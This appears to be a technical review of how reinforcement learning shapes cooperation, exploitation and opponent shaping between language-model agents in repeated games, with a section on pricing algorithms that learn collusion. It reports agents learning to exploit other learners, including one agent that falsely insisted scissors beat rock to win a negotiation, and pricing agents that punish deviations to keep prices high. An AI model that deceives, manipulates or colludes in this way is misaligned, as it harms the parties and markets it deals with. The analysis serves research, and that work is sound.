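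The size of the payoffs also affects cooperation, although multiplying them all by ten leaves the equilibria unchanged. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had three commercial models play 1,800 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in five languages, with penalties multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Every model cooperated more at the two higher stakes than at the lowest, and the same was true in every language when the models' results were combined. Claude 3.5 Haiku's cooperation rate rose by about 25 percentage points, while Mistral Large's hardly changed. The change was largest in French. Cooperation was always labelled "Option B", so a bias towards that label could have raised the overall rate, but it would not explain why the rate changed with the stakes.

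In training, the same payoffs can appear in both the prompt and the reward. Increasing them in the prompt changes the agent's starting policy, while increasing them in the reward changes how much each round alters the policy, unless the algorithm rescales rewards. An experimenter who changes both at once cannot tell the two effects apart.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CoopShift*, traced cooperation through the stages of a model's training. They took seven model families and compared the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a supervised version fine-tuned on example answers and an aligned version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds, with the last 2 or the last 40 rounds in the prompt. The table shows average cooperation rates with 40 rounds visible, over four payoff settings:

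| Game | Cooperative action | Base | Supervised | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common resource | Limit one's own extraction | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation (a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma) | Pay to benefit the others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for a benefit that everyone gets | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance (similar to the Stag Hunt) | Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

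In the donation game, the base models cooperated about equally often at the most and least favourable payoffs, so their 54 per cent cooperation rate may reflect indifference to the payoffs more than a cooperative strategy. But they cooperated 87 per cent of the time in Assurance, so they were not choosing at random in every game. The supervised and aligned models rarely cooperated in the donation game, whereas GPT-4o's neutral strategies almost always cooperated in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. It is therefore unsafe to assume an untested model starts out cooperative.

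Lengthening the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 in the supervised ones and 10.9 in the aligned ones. Most of the difference between the base and aligned models was already present after supervised training, and the further drop in the aligned models could be due to chance. These rates come from whole games, so they reflect both the starting policy and the history it produces. A model that defects after its partner defects changes the record that both will see next, so a small difference in policy can grow over 200 rounds without any learning.

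For the same reason, a model's choice in a one-shot game is a poor guide to how it will play a repeated one. The aligned models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the supervised ones in one-shot public goods games, but 0.8 points less often in repeated games. The models also reacted to past play when it should not have affected their choice. When told that the current round was the last, they contributed 12 to 16 points less often on average if they could see earlier rounds than if they could not, although keeping the money paid more in both cases. A model that reacts to its partner's past actions after reinforcement learning may therefore have already done so before it.

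### Training that overcomes the start

The main evidence that a language model can escape its starting policy through training comes from Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three ten-round games. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It used the labels A and B to disguise the game, which the models had probably seen in pretraining. In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. In Trust-and-Split, they exchange messages about how much each values a set of coins before claiming a share.

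The ordinary method, a multi-agent form of GRPO with self-play, compares each game's return with the average return of other games that share its random seed. It led to greedy play in every game and model family. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all models began with average rewards above the 1 point that mutual defection gives, then drifted down towards it. In the negotiation games, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back, while Llama and Gemma started low and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their values and then claimed all the coins.

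Piche and colleagues plot average rewards and do not state how often the untrained models cooperated. If both players cooperate independently with probability $p$ in every round, each earns on average

$$1 + 3p - p^2$$

A cooperation rate of 10 per cent gives a reward of 1.29, 50 per cent gives 2.25 and 90 per cent gives 2.89. A starting reward above 1 could therefore mean anything from occasional to almost constant cooperation. Qwen agents trained by the ordinary rule against a mix of current and earlier versions of themselves finished with a reward of 1.0, which corresponds to cooperating less than 2 per cent of the time.

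Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that Piche and colleagues adapted to language models, produced the opposite result. In round $t$, it replaces the agent's own advantage $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has recently done better than usual, the term reinforces actions that benefit the other player. If it has done worse, the term reinforces actions that hurt the other player.

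Suppose cooperating now lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values used for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the previous five rounds, the total is $-1 + 3.3 = 2.3$, and the update makes cooperation more likely. If it was −1 in each round, the total is $-1 - 3.3 = -4.3$, and the update makes cooperation less likely. Over many games, the agent learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

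With this term, Qwen agents averaged 2.96 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, equivalent to about 96 per cent cooperation. Both sets of runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in whether $\beta$ was 0.5 or zero, so the starting policy alone cannot explain both outcomes. Without knowing the starting cooperation rate, however, we cannot tell how much of the 96 per cent the agents learned and how much the method preserved.

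In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated in the first round against a constant defector and then defected. An untrained model prompted to play tit-for-tat behaved similarly, so this kind of reciprocity needs no training in that game. In the two negotiation games, the prompt did not produce robust cooperation, so the trained agents' results there are better evidence of learning. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents earned 109.8 per round with each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. Against a greedy opponent, the trained agents earned 82.0, while an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3.

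The method failed on some seeds. Of eight, one became unstable in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two ended at the greedy reward in each negotiation game. Piche and colleagues link these failures to a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate answers and those used in training. They also used the ordinary rule to train new agents against frozen partners. A Qwen agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because exploitation did not increase its reward.

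These experiments gave the agents good conditions for moving away from their starting policies. The models sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. Each player makes 1,280 choices in a batch of 128 ten-round games, so an action with a probability of 1 per cent would appear about 13 times. The Prisoner's Dilemma runs had no penalty for diverging from the original model, and the negotiation runs had one with a weight of 0.001, with rewards divided by 100. By the two-action formula for such penalties, a steady advantage of one point could still raise an action's probability from 1 per cent to over 99 per cent.

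The incentives were also clear, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting scores 1 or 2 points more than cooperating in every round. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for winning hidden-role games, where the result depends on a long conversation and several other players. In One Night Werewolf, the average reward ended close to where it began. When they instead rewarded correct guesses about hidden roles, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55 to 78 per cent.

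Noise can prevent learning even when the rewards are suitable. When Piche and colleagues removed the shared-seed baseline from Advantage Alignment in Trust-and-Split, the agents stayed near their original policy and earned 27.0 per round, close to the 27.5 that two fully greedy agents earn. Someone who saw only those rewards could wrongly conclude that the agents had learned to be greedy, when they had learned nothing.

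It is unclear how strong a starting bias the agents can overcome, because Piche and colleagues did not vary the bias or report the action probabilities in each state. Advantage Alignment may work especially poorly when the starting policies are nearly deterministic. Its added term multiplies two advantages, and both are zero if every game in a batch goes the same way, so the term would have little effect on two models that almost always defect.

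Tennant and colleagues also found that training overrode a model's early tendencies. With ordinary game rewards, gemma-2-2b-it learned to defect against both tit-for-tat and another learning model. Reversing the action labels changed its early behaviour but not the overall course of learning. Swapping the labels' meanings at test time still changed the trained model's behaviour, because it had tied what it learned to those particular tokens.

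They then used the selfish policy as a new start, switching after 500 episodes of game rewards to another 500 with rewards that favoured cooperation. Cooperation partly returned, but not to the level of models trained on those rewards for all 1,000 episodes. The selfish start may have slowed learning, but these models also had half as many episodes to learn cooperation.

### Training that strengthens a habit

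Reinforcement learning can also strengthen an existing habit when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for answers in ordinary language. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90 per cent, while a constant reward changed nothing. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a useful habit of this kind, gained little or got worse under random rewards.

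Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. When they removed it, random rewards gave no reliable gain and the results varied widely between seeds. The two-action softmax learner may explain this. When random rewards have an average advantage of zero, the expected change in its logit gap is also zero, so an action that starts at a probability of 65 per cent reaches 99 per cent before 1 per cent in about 57 per cent of runs. Noise alone can therefore make the policy nearly deterministic, but it only slightly favours the action that was more likely at the start.

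Other researchers dispute the clipping explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. They find that clipping does make the policy more deterministic, as Park and colleagues also found. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. It adds that a mismatched prompt format probably made the untrained model look worse than it was, which would inflate the apparent gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the cause unsettled but finds that researchers agree a strong prior can outweigh the reward.

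Policies can also narrow when the rewards are informative. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven models trained with three algorithms and no penalty for leaving the original model. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gain. The change in entropy at each step depends on how an action's probability varies with its advantage:

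$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\bigr)$$

A policy's entropy falls when its likely actions are also the better ones, and rises when unlikely actions earn more reward. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* found that the covariance between an action's probability and its advantage was mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

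None of these experiments had a second learner, and some of their results do not carry over to games. In a game such as the Stag Hunt, a player's best action depends on what the other player tends to do, whereas the correct answer to a mathematics problem does not depend on the model's habits. Falling entropy also does not always accompany better performance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Piche and colleagues, ordinary training left the agents almost deterministic and with lower rewards than they had at the start.

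The covariance formula is still useful for distinguishing a strengthened habit from a new one. An agent that mostly cooperates in a given state must become equally likely to cooperate and defect before it can mostly defect, so its entropy in that state first rises to 0.69 nats and then falls. If entropy falls from the first update, training is probably reinforcing the original preference. This test requires the entropy of the actions in each state, because the usual average over all tokens also includes the wording of the model's reasoning, which can become less varied while its choice of action stays the same.

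## A case study: opponent shaping between language models

In October 2025, Garcia Segura and colleagues reported the first attempt to train one language model to shape another's learning. Starting policies distorted some of their runs, producing a false positive and a false negative. They investigated these two cases closely, but their other results could more easily contain the same errors.

### How ShapeLLM trains a shaper

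Their method, ShapeLLM, builds on two earlier ones. LOLA requires the opponent's learning rule and accounts for only one opponent update. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed both restrictions by treating the opponent's learning as part of a longer game. The shaper plays a series of episodes, called a trial, against an opponent that updates after each episode, and it maximises its total reward over the trial. If cooperating early leads the opponent to cooperate later, the shaper's total reward rises, so it can learn this strategy through ordinary reinforcement learning.

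Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, distinguish two kinds of memory that a shaper needs. History covers the current episode and makes policies such as tit-for-tat possible. Context covers the earlier episodes of the trial and shows how the opponent is changing. Without context, a shaper has to keep one policy throughout the trial, and the opponent can learn the best response to it. Khan and colleagues stored both kinds of memory in a recurrent network, whose state carries over from one episode to the next. Language models lack this state, so ShapeLLM puts the memory into the prompt. The shaper sees the last joint outcome and a tally of all earlier outcomes in the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3".

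Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, and each chooses an action by producing a single token. Any token other than the two action labels earns one point less than the lowest payoff in the game. A trial consists of five parallel games, each with five episodes of 20 rounds, for 500 rounds in all. The opponent is a naive learner that sees only the last joint outcome and updates with PPO after every episode, using the 100 rounds just played. The shaper also uses PPO but updates only once, at the end of the trial. The opponent's fifth update comes after the shaper's last reward, so only the first four can affect the total reward that the shaper maximises.

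Training lasted 200 to 300 epochs. If an epoch is one trial, the opponent made 1,000 to 1,500 updates. The experimenters then froze both policies and had each pair play 100 more games.

### What the shapers earned

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
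| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

These are average rewards per round over five seeds, or ten for the naive pairs in the last three games. In Chicken, every naive pair reached one of the two pure equilibria, and the average of 2.00 means each player got its preferred equilibrium in half the runs.

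In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the two averages imply that the shaper defected while the opponent cooperated in about 97 per cent of rounds. The opponent averaged 0.10 per round but could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues say their shapers guide opponents towards "exploitable equilibria", and Piche and colleagues repeat the description. It fits Chicken, where swerving is the best response to a player who goes straight. It does not fit the Prisoner's Dilemma or Matching Pennies, because in both games the opponent could have earned more by changing its strategy. In Matching Pennies, the opponent lost almost every round, and choosing at random would have brought its average to zero.

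These opponents were still learning, so something must have kept them from finding the better action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper's cooperation started high, dropped sharply, stayed level and then slowly declined. One plausible explanation is that the opponent came to cooperate almost always while the shaper's cooperation was level, and that its near-deterministic policy then changed too slowly to keep up with the decline. Exploitation continued when the experimenters extended the final games to 100 rounds, but this doesn't test the explanation because the opponent could no longer learn.

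The result in Matching Pennies also depends on the opponent's learning speed. With the settings used for the other games, naive learners settled on deterministic strategies instead of hovering around the mixed equilibrium, so the experimenters cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth for this game. This made the shaper's learning rate about 2.4 times its opponent's, whereas in the main runs of the other games it was at most a tenth of the opponent's. A slowly changing opponent is easier to predict, and the shaper's reward of 0.99 means it predicted its opponent's choice in 99.5 per cent of rounds.

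### A naive learner that looked like a shaper

The shaper sees more than its opponent, so its advantage might come from the extra information alone. To check this, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two naive learners and gave one a tally of the outcomes so far in the current episode. The tally made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Matching Pennies. But in Chicken, the player with the tally earned 2.60 and the other 1.38. The player with the tally got its preferred equilibrium in four of the five runs, which looked like shaping even though it wasn't trained to shape its opponent.

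In 40 per cent of rounds at the beginning of training, the player with the tally was already going straight while the other swerved. Small differences at the start can decide a game of Chicken, so the experimenters ran a control that changed only the other player's action labels, from S and G to N and M. With the new labels, the player with the tally swerved while the other went straight in 46 per cent of the early rounds. After training, the player with the tally earned 1.00 and the other player earned 3.00 in every run.

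This control shows that having more information did not produce the advantage, but the tally may still have had an effect. In the original runs, the two players were copies of one model with the same labels and payoffs, and their prompts differed only in the tally. The added text therefore probably caused the lopsided start by changing the model's choices before it had learned anything. Shapers have a similar tally in their prompts, so their starting policies probably also differ from those of naive learners with the same labels.

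Against the opponent with labels N and M, a ShapeLLM shaper earned 2.99 and its opponent 1.01. This is the strongest evidence for shaping in Chicken, because a naive learner with a tally had always lost to an opponent with that start. But the shaper differed in learning rate as well as training objective. Its learning rate was $1.41 \times 10^{-7}$, a tenth of the $1.41 \times 10^{-6}$ used for both naive learners. Slower learning alone often wins in Chicken, so a naive learner with the shaper's learning rate might have done just as well, but the experiments did not include one. There is some evidence against this explanation, because the shaper's probability of swerving fell sharply early in training in the main Chicken runs, so it was not simply waiting for its opponent to yield.

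The control also had a smaller memory than ShapeLLM, because its tally reset after every episode while the shaper's tally covers the whole trial. According to a third-party summary of the version Garcia Segura and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, they later removed parts of the shaper's memory in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shaping failed when they removed the context alone and when they removed both history and context. This suggests the shaper used the record of earlier episodes. However, removing text from a prompt can also change the starting policy, so this test needs the same check as the Chicken result.

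### Policies that did not move

The false negative came from a test of whether the results depended on the wording of the prompt. Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the actions and payoffs in reverse order and changed nothing else. With this prompt, both players started out cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing heads in Matching Pennies and swerving in Chicken in about 99 per cent of rounds.

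In some runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the policies never changed. The experimenters attribute this to a lack of exploration and to the fairly high rewards both players already get from mutual cooperation or mutual swerving. The agents in those runs were learning only to predict their rewards, so the training loss can fall while the policy stays the same. PPO trains this prediction alongside the policy, and the shaper has to learn to predict its return over a whole trial from randomly initialised weights. At the default weighting, the prediction error was at first orders of magnitude larger than the policy's part of the training objective, and the experimenters had already reduced the weighting for this reason.

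To fix this, they added an entropy bonus. A bonus on the model's whole vocabulary would have rewarded invalid answers, so they converted the logits of the two action labels into a two-way distribution and rewarded only its entropy. The bonus started at 0.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.7 in Chicken. Unlike a permanent bonus, it could not keep the final policy away from the best response, because it decayed to zero.

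With the bonus, the shaper earned 3.99 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and its opponent 0.02. In Chicken the averages were 2.77 and 1.23. Four of the five shapers earned about 3, but in the fifth run both players kept swerving and earned 2 each, although the shaper could have gained a point per round by going straight. The 2.77 average therefore reflects one complete failure rather than slightly weaker shaping in every run.

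The experimenters changed the shaper's learning rate as well as the bonus. In the reversed-order Prisoner's Dilemma, the learning rate was about 4.5 times as high as in the main run. In Matching Pennies, where they report that no bonus was needed, it was about 19 times as high. The learning rate stayed the same only in Chicken, so the Chicken result is the clearest evidence that the bonus itself made the policies start to change.

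Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that ShapeLLM still works from nearly deterministic starting policies if the agents explore enough. The final rewards are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the shaper can earn high rewards from these starts without shaping its opponent. If the opponent starts by cooperating 99 per cent of the time and its policy stays frozen, a shaper that learns to defect earns nearly 4 and the opponent nearly 0. In Chicken, a shaper that learns to go straight against a frozen swerving opponent earns nearly 3. In both cases, the shaper's new action is the best response to the opponent's starting policy, so a naive learner with an entropy bonus could find it too.

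In Matching Pennies, the shaper wins when the coins match. Both players started by choosing heads in about 99 per cent of rounds, so the shaper's average reward at the start was about 0.98. After training it was 0.98 according to the results table, or 0.94 according to the text. The opponent had a strong incentive to switch to tails, so the policies may well have changed during training, but the shaper's final reward was close to what the starting policies already gave it.

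The experimenters don't report results for two naive learners given the reversed prompt, which would have been the natural comparison. They list the entropy bonus among the shaper's settings but don't make clear whether the opponent received it too. If only the shaper did, it could explore while its opponent stayed near a starting policy that was easy to exploit.

### Opponents with other starts

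In the main robustness test, Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the opponent's starting policy by changing its action labels. They wanted opponents that would choose the first action (cooperate, heads or swerve) with probability 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. For each game, they tried all 325 pairs of capital letters as labels and measured the model's action probabilities in the five prompts that a naive learner can receive. For each target, they selected the pair whose action probabilities had the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, averaged over the five prompts. They then trained a new shaper against each opponent.

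The table shows how the players behaved with the chosen labels before training and what they earned after it. The averages over the five prompts were calculated for this report.

| Game | Target | Labels | Opening round | Range over five prompts | Average | Shaper earned | Opponent earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.75 | H, K | 0.60 | 0.60–0.89 | 0.75 | 3.99 | 0.01 |
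| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.50 | N, Y | 0.68 | 0.38–0.87 | 0.66 | 3.95 | 0.04 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.25 | I, X | 0.12 | 0.12–0.75 | 0.33 | 3.98 | 0.07 |
| Matching Pennies | 0.75 | S, Y | 0.71 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.73 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| Matching Pennies | 0.50 | N, Y | 0.48 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.52 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Matching Pennies | 0.25 | N, M | 0.30 | 0.13–0.36 | 0.23 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 0.75 | T, K | 0.61 | 0.61–0.90 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
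| Chicken | 0.50 | N, M | 0.41 | 0.37–0.71 | 0.50 | 2.99 | 1.01 |
| Chicken | 0.25 | T, F | 0.24 | 0.02–0.47 | 0.26 | 2.95 | 1.05 |

The shapers succeeded against all nine opponents, which is good evidence that the main results did not depend on one lucky pair of labels. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent with labels I and X usually defected at the start but ended up almost always cooperating with a shaper that defected, so its cooperation cannot have come from a cooperative starting policy that never changed.

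However, the targets describe these opponents poorly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent with the 0.5 target cooperated with an average probability of 0.66, and in the opening round it was more cooperative than the opponent with the 0.75 target. For the opponent with the 0.25 target, the one prompt in which it cooperated with probability 0.75 accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total divergence from its target. How an opponent responds to past play matters at least as much as its average cooperation rate, because a shaper can only reward and punish an opponent through later rounds.

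Garcia Segura and colleagues also report that more cooperative opponents ended up with lower rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponents' rewards rose from 0.01 to 0.07 as the target fell, but the 0.07 reward has a margin of error of 0.07. The opening probabilities are also not in the same order as the targets, so these three opponents are weak evidence of a trend.

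Another problem is that the shaper's settings changed with the opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, PPO's clipping range, which limits how far each batch of experience moves the policy, was 0.2 for the shaper facing the 0.75 opponent, 0.005 against the 0.50 opponent and 0.0001 against the 0.25 opponent. Shapers reduced their cooperation more quickly against more cooperative opponents, and the experimenters inferred that initially uncooperative opponents must be encouraged for longer before a shaper can exploit them. But the shapers that changed more quickly also had looser clipping limits, which could explain the whole pattern.

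In Chicken, the shaper's learning rate against the 0.25 opponent was less than half what it was against the other two. That opponent was the least likely to swerve, so the lower rate may have helped the shaper. In Matching Pennies, the learning rate was highest against the 0.25 opponent.

The experimenters adjusted these settings mainly for stability, because outcomes varied widely between seeds with the default values. They do not report how many combinations they tried. The results show that, for each of these starts, some settings allow a shaper to succeed. Testing whether one fixed version of ShapeLLM succeeds against an opponent whose start is unknown would require a different experiment, with the settings chosen in advance.

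The starting policies also covered a moderate range, and no opponent was nearly deterministic across all five prompts. In the closest case, the 0.25 opponent in Chicken swerved with probability 0.02 on one prompt. When the reversed prompt produced nearly deterministic starting policies, some runs failed until the experimenters changed the algorithm.

These experiments changed only the opponent's labels, not the shaper's. The shaper's starting policy did change when the experimenters presented the payoffs as a table, in a format copied from the model's own output. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper then earned an average of 3.50 and its opponent 0.53. These averages imply that the shaper exploited a cooperating opponent in 74 to 86 per cent of rounds, compared with about 97 per cent in the main experiment. Garcia Segura and colleagues suggest that the shaper's own starting policy caused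 the shortfall, because varying the opponent's starting policy had made little difference.

They did not test that explanation by varying the shaper's labels while keeping the prompt format fixed. The table format changed both players' starting policies and how the model read the payoffs. The shaper's clipping range was also 0.00001, a tenth of its value in the main experiment. A shaper that was still moving towards full exploitation when training ended would have produced the same shortfall.

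### One long training run or many fresh starts

In the methods that ShapeLLM adapts, the opponent starts over in every trial. Lu and colleagues give the players new parameters at the start of each trial, and in their small matrix games the opponent then makes 100 updates. Khan and colleagues draw a new opponent from a fixed distribution at the start of each trial. A shaper trained this way repeatedly faces the opponent's starting policy, so it has to learn how to influence new learners.

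Garcia Segura and colleagues say the players are initialised "at the beginning of training" and mention no later reset. They also evaluate each shaper with the opponent that trained alongside it. Both facts suggest that the opponent kept its parameters from one trial to the next. The results also suggest this, because if the opponent with labels I and X had started afresh in each trial, it would have had only five updates to go from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating.

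Without resets, each run follows a single path from the starting policies to the final ones. The shaper's tally returns to zero at the start of every trial while the opponent keeps everything it has learned, so the shaper has no record of how the opponent's behavior developed. The shaper's objective also ends with the trial, so training never directly rewards it for giving up payoff in one trial to gain in a later one. The long decline in its cooperation is therefore better understood as a series of small adjustments to a changing opponent than as a plan for the whole of training.

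In the Prisoner's Dilemma, training one player with ShapeLLM led the pair to an outcome that two naive learners never reached. This is evidence that the shaper influenced its opponent's learning, but not that the finished shaper could do the same to a new opponent. By the end of training, its partner had long been cooperating, so the shaper may have lost whatever behaviour first encouraged that cooperation. For example, a shaper that now always defects would earn 4 per round from its old partner but give a new learner no reason to cooperate.

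Training against a continuing opponent can be reasonable. Language models that keep learning after deployment would not periodically return to their starting policies either, and a shaper that succeeds only once could still do harm.

### The Stag Hunt runs

When two naive learners played the Stag Hunt, nine of the ten runs ended with both hunting hare and one with both hunting stag, which gives the average reward of 1.30. With a shaper, all five runs ended with both hunting stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues take this as evidence that shaping can solve coordination problems.

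All ten baseline runs used the same pretrained model, prompt and labels, so the players began with essentially the same policies. New seeds changed only the random choices during training. Nine of the ten runs ended at hare, but that result applies only to these starting policies and does not measure how often naive learners in general end up there. These are probably policies from which learning usually leads to hare but chance can still lead to stag.

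A modest change in the shaper's start could therefore have changed the outcome. The tally in its prompt may have made it more likely to hunt stag, just as a tally seems to have made the naive learner in Chicken more likely to go straight. The shaper's learning rate was also about one-seventeenth of its opponent's. In the Stag Hunt, a player that tends to hunt stag and changes slowly can lead a faster learner to do the same without any shaping. The experimenters list no starting probabilities for this game and did not repeat the controls that had revealed the false positive in Chicken, so these runs don't show whether the outcome came from shaping or from a favourable start.

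The modified Prisoner's Dilemma provides firmer evidence that a shaper can promote cooperation. The modification raised only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6. The opponent could still gain a point in any round by defecting against a cooperator, and all ten naive pairs ended in mutual defection. With a shaper, both players cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds. If the shaper had merely started out cooperative and changed slowly, its opponent would have learned to defect, so at some point the shaper's behaviour must have made cooperation more rewarding for the opponent than defection. The shaper's starting policy may already have responded to past play in a way that rewarded cooperation, because pretrained models often do, and the experiment does not show how much of this response the shaper learned.

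## Testing what the trained policies do

Very different policies can earn the same final rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four policies below all cooperate in every round when each plays against a copy of itself. The table shows their moves after each joint outcome, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Policy | Opening round | After both cooperated | After only the other cooperated | After only the agent cooperated | After both defected | Reward per round against a copy |
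|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | D | 3 |
| Grim trigger (one-round memory) | C | C | D | D | D | 3 |
| Pavlov | C | C | D | D | C | 3 |

The policies differ only in how they respond to outcomes that never occur when two copies play each other, so even very long records of their games would look the same. This problem also arises in pricing. Chica and colleagues prove that their Q-learners can sustain the same high price either without punishment or with grim trigger, whose punishment is stored in the Q-table but never happens in play.

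To tell such policies apart, experimenters have to create situations that ordinary play does not reach. They usually switch learning off first so that the policies stay fixed during the test.

### Forcing one deviation

In a forced-deviation test, the experimenter makes one player defect for a single round and then lets both players follow their own policies again. With the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, pairs of identical policies respond as follows:

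| Policy of both players | Play after the forced defection | Change in the deviator's discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Both cooperate at once | +1.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting forever | −8.9 |
| Grim trigger | Both defect forever | −17.0 |
| Pavlov | Both defect once, then cooperate | −0.8 |

An unconditional cooperator does not react, so any reaction rules that policy out.

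In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) applied the test to pairs of Q-learners that set prices. They trained each pair until neither firm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Then they forced one firm to undercut its rival for one period, at the price that maximised its immediate profit. On average over 1,000 runs, the rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually over five to seven periods. The undercut lowered the undercutting firm's discounted profit in more than 95 per cent of cases, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that the firms had learned to punish deviations.

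In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) object that the firms may simply have learned to return to the old price after any shock. When the researchers forced one firm to raise its price, the rival also responded by cutting its price, although it could have gained customers by keeping it steady.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that a system merely settling back to rest would not overshoot, whereas after a small forced price cut, both firms' next prices fell below the forced price before recovering. That argument works for a system that moves smoothly, but a Q-table has separate entries for every pair of past prices. Two nearly identical situations can therefore lead to very different prices, and prices can overshoot without any punishment.

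*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) tested the objection on 1,024 pairs of trained policies. The rival's price fell after a forced price cut in 1,013 pairs and after a forced price rise in 960. The paper also explains why the old prices return. With 15 prices per firm, there are 225 possible pairs of past prices, and two frozen policies always lead from a given pair of prices to the same next pair. Play must therefore end at a fixed pair of prices or in a repeating cycle. In 914 of the policy pairs, only one such ending existed, so the old prices would have returned after any disturbance.

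Calvano and colleagues had similarly found that in 92 per cent of their runs, every possible pair of prices led back to the long-run prices. They interpreted this as an ability to restart cooperation after any deviation. Both explanations predict this return, so we cannot use it to choose between them. The rival's price cut is more informative but not conclusive, because a firm could punish every departure from the usual price, including price rises, and such a rule can support an equilibrium.

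A test of whether a deviation is profitable also needs a comparison. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested soft actor-critic agents, which use neural networks and choose from a continuous range of prices. After 50,000 periods, 36 per cent of forced undercuts were unprofitable, compared with about 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. At such prices a firm gains almost nothing from undercutting, so even a tiny later loss makes the deviation unprofitable. The test is therefore informative only when prices are high. Frick also reports that PPO agents reached more than 80 per cent of the possible extra profit within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally.

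### Looking for the best response

After a forced deviation, the deviator goes back to its own policy, which may be a poor way to continue. In the tit-for-tat pair above, the deviator lost 8.9 because it and its partner kept taking turns defecting. If it had cooperated in every round after its defection, it would have lost only 1.7.

A best-response test allows for every possible continuation. The experimenter freezes one policy and finds the policy that earns the most against it. The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round, which earns 4 per round instead of 3. With these payoffs and a start of mutual cooperation, the best response to each of the other three policies is to keep cooperating.

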